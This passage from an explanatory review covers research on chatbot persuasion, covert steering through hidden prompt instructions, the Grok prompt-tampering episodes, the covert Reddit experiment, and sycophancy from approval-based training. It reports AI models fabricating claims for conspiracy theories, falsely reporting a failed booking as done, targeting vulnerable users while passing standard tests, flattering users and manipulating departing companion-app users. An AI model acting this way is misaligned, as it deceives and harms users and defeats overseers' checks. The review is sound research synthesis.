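### How much tailoring adds

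A chatbot with information about its user could choose arguments to suit them, which is called microtargeting when campaigns do it. This helps only if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose one argument shifts tenants' opinions by 10 points and homeowners' by 8, while another does the reverse. If the groups are equal in size, using either argument on everyone produces an average shift of 9 points, and using the more effective argument for each group produces 10.

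In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising chatbots' replies. They gave chatbots the user's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and used the same details to predict which reply would be most persuasive. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%.

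Other studies have found larger effects from tailoring messages. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's personality or political ideology. These messages seemed more persuasive to participants than untailored ones and did more to influence how much they would pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. But only 300 people took part in that comparison, according to Hölbling and colleagues, and small studies can easily overestimate an effect.

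Tailoring a message can also make it less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An experiment that compares well-matched messages with badly matched ones will therefore overstate the benefit of tailoring.

The best estimate is therefore that giving a chatbot a profile of the user makes it slightly more persuasive. Responding to the individual may still help without a profile, because the chatbot can answer what the person has just said. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may come from meeting each person's objections, though conversations also leave room for more claims. Jones and Bergen point out that a chatbot could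 learn far more about someone over many conversations, which the short experiments on tailoring described here did not test.

### When facts become manipulation

Offering someone a true and relevant fact is nearly the opposite of manipulation, because it gives them a reason they can examine. Ethan Porter, a researcher at George Washington University, told Scientific American that the findings show facts can be the foundation of persuasion, even when they contradict what people already believe.

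People can't check dozens of claims during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add some weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with careful reasoning, but the third would mean that chatbots exploit a mental shortcut. The data don't show which of these explains the effect.

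When a second model picks whichever chatbot reply it predicts will shift opinion most, it does so regardless of whether the reply helps the person understand the issue. On Klenk's view, this makes the influence manipulative even if every sentence is true. That view seems too strict for a chatbot that openly argues one side, as a barrister does, but reasonable for one that people consult for neutral advice.

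The case is much clearer when claims are false, because people can't reason well from evidence that doesn't exist, and they rarely notice the falsehoods. In the contest with experts, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theories, about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points.

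The researchers then told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell to 4.6 points. The effect fell partly because the model did not follow the instruction to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. In the other conversations, it kept about 64% of its former effect, mainly by presenting true but suggestive facts without their context.

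The subject matter probably explains why this seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication did not help on policy issues. Most policies have plenty of true arguments on both sides, while a false conspiracy theory has few, so a chatbot confined to the truth soon runs out of arguments. Even for conspiracy theories, making more false claims is not always more persuasive. In a later experiment, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but Claude raised belief by more (23 points against 16). GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

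Jones and Bergen suggest that one test of manipulation is whether people, looking back, endorse how their minds were changed or feel "played". Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot without safeguards had misled them, and used another chatbot to correct its false claims. Belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to below its level before the experiment. Participants seem not to have endorsed the earlier change, although the correction was itself a conversation with a persuasive chatbot and would probably have lowered belief anyway.

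### How long the effects last

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments had kept 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion, slightly more than in the American voter study.

The contest with experts had a much longer follow-up, in which 2,782 participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

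The 1.9 points that remained after ten months are evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep up the pretence for that long. But a single conversation has little long-term effect, so chatbots' long-term influence depends largely on the effect of repeated conversations.

Repeated exposure to a chatbot could strengthen or weaken its persuasive effect. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, while the human persuaders did not. The researchers attribute this to participants discovering that Claude's advice was unreliable. People who discuss politics with a chatbot seldom get such clear evidence that it has misled them.

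## Does chatbot persuasion carry over from experiments to everyday use?

The evidence so far suggests that most chatbot persuasion does not carry over from experiments to everyday use. When a chatbot adds political arguments during ordinary use, many people never see them, and those who do barely change their minds. Survey experiments ensure that participants have a long conversation about a political issue, which few people choose to have with a chatbot. But the evidence from real use is thin, consisting mainly of one good field experiment, some early reports from election campaigns, and two episodes in which chatbots addressed people who did not know the source of the messages.

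### A covert persuader in daily use

The closest thing to a direct test is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built an assistant resembling ChatGPT, with web search and voice, and emailed invitations to almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, even though the researchers offered payment. Participants used the assistant for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they would come to know and trust it, and could bring over their preferences from whichever chatbot they already used.

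In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups:

- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people got the same assistant without the instruction.
- 632 people also got the ordinary assistant, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

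A mild hidden instruction told the assistant to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, money or automation, and to add one or two sentences for or against UBI. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. The instruction stayed in place for eight weeks, and every participant earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

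The covert arguments moved people 0.034 SD toward the side the assistant took (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069). The single overt conversation moved them 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. The researchers also treated one survey question, on payments of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. On that measure, the covert arguments shifted the vote toward the assistant's side by 1 percentage point, and the overt conversation shifted it by 21. The confidence interval for the covert shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert arguments may have had no effect on the vote.

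The comparison somewhat overstates the overt conversation's advantage, because the survey measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey a month later but dropped it after seeing how small the covert effect was. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which a chatbot's effect on views about immigration fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale over five weeks, so 57% of it remained. If the effect of the UBI conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.20 SD after five weeks, six times the covert effect.

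### Why the covert effect was so small

Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation in which universal basic income (UBI) came up. The researchers chose the topic because it touches on everyday concerns such as work and money, and they expected it to come up with nearly everyone. After five weeks, it had come up with only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. These changes almost doubled the share by the end of the study, but the assistant still raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

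To see how much of the gap this explains, we can divide the average effect by the share of people who met the topic:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD per exposed person

This step assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never encountered the topic, which seems reasonable. Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation but count only people whose assistant argued its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 0.068 SD (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136).

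Both figures are less than a fifth of 0.36. If limited exposure were the only cause, the covert group should have moved by 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 SD. Limited exposure therefore reduced the effect by a factor of 1.7, and other causes reduced it by a further factor of about six.

The main reason is probably that the arguments were so brief. In a typical covert conversation that raised UBI, the sentences naming the policy totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Chatbots persuade largely by making many claims, so a passing remark should have little effect. The arguments against UBI were particularly weak, because the assistant often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts.

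Repeated exposure did not make users much more persuaded either. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict how many opportunities each user would give the chatbot to bring up UBI. The top third of users had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

Fading of the effect over time may also have contributed. The estimated effect per exposed person was 0.14 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, and 0.087 SD among those with an opening in the previous week. These people were not a random subset, so the pattern is only suggestive, and even 0.14 is well below 0.36.

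The choice of models does not explain the result. In a separate survey experiment, each of the two models behind the assistant shifted opinion on UBI by more than half a standard deviation in one conversation.

Covert persuasion can evidently work when something else, such as payment, guarantees that the topic comes up. In a pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with an assistant that had a hidden instruction to defend social media's effects on mental health. They ended up 0.17 SD more favourable to social media than users whose assistant gave a balanced account. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

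Some users also noticed the steering. People with the covert assistant rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by 0.12 and 0.13 SD), and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). Velez and colleagues argue that a company would risk driving users away by steering them covertly. That risk is still rather hypothetical, since people with the covert assistant trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But it would probably grow if the assistant argued harder, because people rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD higher than a neutral one on whether it was trying to persuade them.

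### From one conversation to an electorate

Chen and colleagues distinguish two steps in persuasion: a voter must receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments measure only the second. The effect on a whole electorate depends on both, and also on what happens afterwards:

overall change = reach × effect × persistence − counter-persuasion

Reach is the share of voters who have the conversation, and effect is the average change among them. Persistence is the fraction of that change that remains when they vote. Counter-persuasion is the amount of change that opposing messages reverse.

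Suppose 2% of voters have one overt conversation worth 21 points, as in the UBI experiment:

0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points

This estimate is an upper limit unless the people persuaded go on to persuade others, because it assumes that the effect doesn't fade and that nobody argues back. If 40% of the effect persists, roughly as the 2025 survey experiments found after a month, the change falls to 0.17 points. It falls further, to 0.08 points, if the other side has equally effective conversations with 1% of voters.

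Persuasion also depends on the subject. In the American voter experiment, where participants already knew of the candidates, only about one in 25 said they had changed how they intended to vote. At that rate, chatbots that reached 2% of voters would change at most 0.08% of votes, even if the effect did not fade.

Covert steering has a tiny effect on each person but could reach everyone who uses a popular chatbot. If 30% of voters used an assistant whose hidden instruction moved them by 1 point on average, including those who never encounter the topic, the overall change would be 0.3 points. That is not far below the 0.42 points from overt conversations with 2% of voters. The true effect could be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They acknowledge that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

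Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots would cost campaigns $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to them, compared with $100 for traditional methods. In their experiments, the chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. The estimated saving is hard to exploit at present, because a campaign can buy a large television audience far more easily than it can arrange a large number of conversations.

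Sometimes voters raise politics with a chatbot themselves, so nobody has to pay to start the conversation. An Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues found that 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. At 0.51%, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections or voting roughly every 20 weeks. Across millions of users that is a lot of political discussion, but the people who start it are likely to be the most politically engaged, who tend to be the hardest to persuade.

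### What a determined company could do differently

The UBI experiment tested one issue and one style of instruction on paid volunteers. Parts of its design probably made the covert effect larger. Payment kept people talking, the researchers added features that created openings for persuasion, and opinions can shift more on an obscure policy than on a familiar one.

Other features of the experiment probably made the measured effect smaller. The consent form warned participants that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have put some of them on guard. The researchers used written instructions to make the models persuasive and did not train them to persuade. They also deliberately kept the instructions restrained, and a company less worried about detection could have its chatbot argue at greater length.

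A company could also steer people through the sources its chatbot selects. An assistant might never volunteer an opinion on UBI but consult only pro-UBI outlets when asked about welfare. The main experiment did not test this. In the social media pilot, the assistant's instructions included searching for favourable evidence, but they also covered other things, so the effect of the sources alone is unknown.

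Another option would be to give the chatbot a general political slant, which could affect answers on hundreds of subjects and so would not depend on users raising one particular topic. Velez and colleagues point out that this would also give outside auditors more chances to catch it, by repeatedly sending the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. An audit can work even if no individual user notices the slant, because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes.

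### Campaigns that text voters with AI

Political campaigns began to make serious use of conversational AI before the 2026 US midterm elections. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI" but had decided to let chatbots text voters so that more people would feel heard. Such chatbots work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day.

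Besides trying to change voters' minds, the bots record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this information to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). People in the political texting business disagree about whether AI will transform it or texts will remain a limited and annoying tool.

The only available response rate is low. In a campaign cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbots, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Between 0.17% and 0.34% of the targeted voters therefore had a long conversation. Even if each of those conversations moved opinion by 21 points, which is a generous assumption for a candidate, opinion among the targeted voters would shift by at most 0.07 points. One campaign may not be typical, and a response rate does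 not measure whether anyone changed their vote. But this rate suggests that the example above, in which 2% of all voters had a full conversation, was optimistic for unsolicited texts.

### Grok's unprompted claims

A chatbot's owner already has an audience. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case that began with a question about a baseball player's statistics. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The claims stopped within a few hours and many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Engadget's *Grok kept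 talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI promised safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

It is unknown whether the replies persuaded anyone, but the episode shows that steering a widely used chatbot can take as little as one edit. In contrast to the UBI experiment, Grok raised its topic even when it was irrelevant. This meant users were exposed to the message, but it also made the steering obvious within hours.

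PolitiFact reports that in an earlier incident, in February 2025, users discovered that someone had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation. Leaving something out is less conspicuous than changing the subject, and it can be done while answering the user's own question. Users found this alteration too, but known cases are a biased sample because they exclude steering that nobody has noticed.

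### The covert experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, which avoids the problem of attention in another way. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that a human reviewed the comments before they were posted. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* puts the number of comments at more than a thousand. Some accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

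*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o had written in the style of the forum at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. But the contractors judged how persuasive the arguments seemed, which Chen and colleagues note is rarely correlated with how much a message changes opinions, so the ratings are a poor baseline.

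The 98th percentile is also a ranking against other users, so it doesn't measure how many minds changed or for how long. The forum's users had asked for counter-arguments, so the result is weak evidence about people who have not. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the quality of the arguments and how much from the invented life stories. A reader who gives weight to an invented survivor's testimony is reasoning sensibly from a false premise, which makes those comments manipulation by almost any definition. Linch argues that the dishonesty makes the test more realistic, because anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would also lie. That is a fair point about malicious operators, but it applies less to a company with a reputation to protect.

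The researchers had not obtained informed consent. The university stood by its approval of the study but said that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit issued what it called formal legal demands against the researchers. They then withdrew the study, according to a headline in the University of Lucerne's *Secret ‘AI’ experiment* (2025). In the same piece, an ethics professor criticised the lack of consent.

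This is a problem for the evidence as well as the ethics, because the findings never went through normal scientific review. It also illustrates a difficulty for the whole field, since telling people about an experiment may make them more wary, as it may have done in the UBI study, while keeping it secret exposes them to manipulation they never agreed to.

### Whether missing evidence means missing persuasion

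Simon and Tadepalli both conclude that the survey experiments provide little evidence about real influence. Besides the problem of getting people's attention, Simon points to the difficulty of changing their existing views. He applies this to benefits as well as harms, so a chatbot meant to talk people out of conspiracy theories or smoking would face the same obstacles as one built for propaganda.

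Tadepalli adds that people who join a study have volunteered their attention, probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default. The UBI experiment supports the point about attention. It fits the other two less well, because the covert and overt groups came from the same pool of volunteers and used the same assistant, yet only the overt conversation moved opinion much.

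Tadepalli also looks for evidence of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, which came to at least $187 million. If AI messages were changing minds, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. He finds a similar lack of impact in the covert operations that states have run with ChatGPT.

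The argument from the polls is weak. The results of AI-made advertisements reveal little about the effects of conversations. Polls also miss for many reasons, and with errors of four points, a shift of 0.42 points in either direction would be undetectable. The midterms are therefore evidence against a very large effect, which few researchers expected, but not against one that could decide a close race.

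One reply to the sceptics is that persuasion is badly measured. Linch considers it less well understood than AI's abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, partly because published experiments lag behind the latest models and partly because ethical limits restrict what researchers can test. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and estimates that current systems' persuasiveness is somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional.

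The UBI experiment, published several weeks after Linch's article, weakens this reply. It measured everyday covert persuasion directly, and its confidence interval excludes any effect much above 0.07 SD for the kind of instruction it used. Poor measurement is still a good reply for anything that nobody has tested in the field, such as biased sources or years of use.

The better reply is that adoption is still at an early stage. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, says there is little evidence so far that anyone is using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, but that this may change. Reach is the term in the calculation most likely to grow, because people are using chatbots for more of their daily lives. If 20% of voters had one overt conversation about a little-known ballot question, instead of 2%, the upper limit would rise from 0.42 to 4.2 points, even if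 the models became no more persuasive.

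## What happens when chatbots are trained to please their users?

A chatbot can also distort people's judgement by agreeing with them. Companies train chatbots partly on what people approve of, and people tend to prefer answers that take their side. This leads to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In experiments, sycophantic chatbots make people more certain they are right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. The evidence that chatbots make people dependent or lonely is weaker, and some people who use them for company feel better for it.

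### How a slight preference becomes flattery

Training on human approval usually has three steps:

1. People rate answers, often by choosing the better of two answers to the same question.
2. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these ratings. It can then score new answers without anyone reading them.
3. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the chatbot from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

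Suppose raters compare an agreeable answer with a frank one and choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The standard reward model converts that preference into a difference in score:

lead of the agreeable answer = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

A chatbot that copied the raters' taste would be agreeable 55% of the time. But training seeks the highest score, and the agreeable answer always scores higher. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the best the chatbot can do is:

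odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(lead ÷ β)

With β at 0.05, a chatbot that starts by flattering users in 20% of its answers (odds of 0.25) ends up flattering them in 93% (odds of about 13.8).

Companies also reward other things, such as accuracy. Suppose a second signal scores the frank answer 0.30 higher. The outcome then depends heavily on how much weight the second signal gets:

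| Signals used in training | Lead of the agreeable answer | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 0.20 | 93% |
| Approval plus accuracy at full weight | −0.10 | 3% |
| Approval plus accuracy at half weight | 0.05 | 41% |

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when 500 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the service. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

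OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

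OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

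### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A few months before the update, an experiment had suggested that training on users' ratings could produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing, and to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had almost always behaved well.

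The researchers then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from how they described themselves, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, this model scored no differently from the original. A good average score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot treats vulnerable people well.

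Neither remedy the researchers tried was reliable. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's test scores. Having another model veto harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and tried to talk the user out of travelling instead.

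As with the simulated feeds that learned to polarise their users, the researchers built the weakness into the simulated people. The experiment therefore does not show how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them. The descriptions of vulnerable users also hinted that they were gullible, although the model still learned to target them without that hint.

Evidence from real people and products supports the general mechanism more than the targeting. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct. OpenAI's update showed that training for approval can also make a widely used product more flattering. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can alone make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

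### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

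Another part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one person who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human commenter said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

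The forum's verdicts reflect the views of the people who vote there, so they are not a neutral standard. The models are also from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so these rates may not apply to current chatbots.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people had judged them to be wrong, then read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the majority. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed their answers compared with the non-sycophantic version, on scales from 1 to 7.

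| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the reply's style nor its label significantly changed these effects, so telling people they are talking to an AI is unlikely to protect them.

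The live chat was the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects. It also lacked an independent judgement of who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised.

Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). These preferences give companies a reason to tolerate sycophancy. The paper's title uses the word "dependence", which seems too strong for a stated willingness to use the model again after one conversation.

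#### Why agreement makes people overconfident

Agreement is useful evidence only if it depends on whether the person is right. Suppose a friend would agree with someone 90% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. A person who starts out 50% sure should become 75% sure after hearing that the friend agrees. If a chatbot agrees 90% of the time whether the person is right or wrong, its agreement provides no information, and the person should stay at 50%. Someone who treats the chatbot's agreement like the friend's will mistakenly become 75% sure.

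*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question, but a user who asks only one can't see that it would probably have said yes to the other. People also seem to be poor at spotting sycophancy. Participants in the Cheng study rated sycophantic replies as about as objective as other replies, according to Fortune (2026).

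*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in politics. Its three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more confident and, according to PsyPost, more inclined to think themselves better than average. The researchers warn of AI "echo chambers", because people preferred the sycophantic chatbots and failed to notice the bias. That worry is reasonable, but it assumes that the effects of short conversations last or accumulate.

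#### Three weeks of flattery

A longer trial found smaller and less consistent effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The chatbot seems to have changed how they felt about their social lives, but they spent no less time with other people.

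Unlike Rathje and colleagues, this team found that sycophancy did not significantly increase how favourably people compared themselves with the average person. It also did not reduce their intellectual humility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral chatbot did.

The results may differ from the Cheng study's partly because the two studies compared flattery with different things. The Cheng study, at least in its imagined dilemmas, compared it with replies that told people they were in the wrong, so the gap between the groups includes the effect of being challenged as well as the effect of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with impartiality, which better isolates the effect of agreement. Their chatbot also forgot each conversation when it ended, and one that remembered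 its user might have had a stronger influence.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

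### Companion chatbots and attachment

Companies that make companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, chat with companion apps such as Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and then say goodbye. They sorted the manipulative replies into six types. In one type, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, and in another it pressed the user with questions.

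Training that rewards long conversations could produce these replies, much as feeds can come to favour whatever prolongs viewing. Instructions to act like a clingy partner could also produce them.

Users' attachment to a chatbot can also grow while their enjoyment of it fades. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long randomised trial in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Relationship-seeking versions increased attachment, most at moderate strength. Distress at the idea of separation rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week on average, and faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. The researchers point out that novelty also wears off in healthy human relationships while attachment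 deepens, so this pattern alone does not show harm.

Some users benefit from companion chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students who received a companion app designed for wellbeing improved more than students who did not. Another study found that daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. A chatbot may therefore help someone who has nobody to talk to, though talking to a person may help more where that is possible.

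### Loneliness outside the laboratory

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not.

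This is a correlation, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects people's social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who use AI companions probably have human friends too.

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from people who mostly use chatbots for practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more, and they met others in person more often. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not detectably change. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot.

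If the effect is real, a chatbot can make people lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone else, even if it doesn't flatter them or pose as a friend. But the result is fragile. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar estimates. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with less than $6 for the others, and the extra money may have made it easier for them to go out.

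The heaviest daily users gained no more from stopping than lighter users did. This is also puzzling, because heavy users should have gained the most if chatbots were taking the place of human company. People who had held their accounts longest did gain more, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may be because AI had become part of their routines.

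## What have generative tools added to propaganda?

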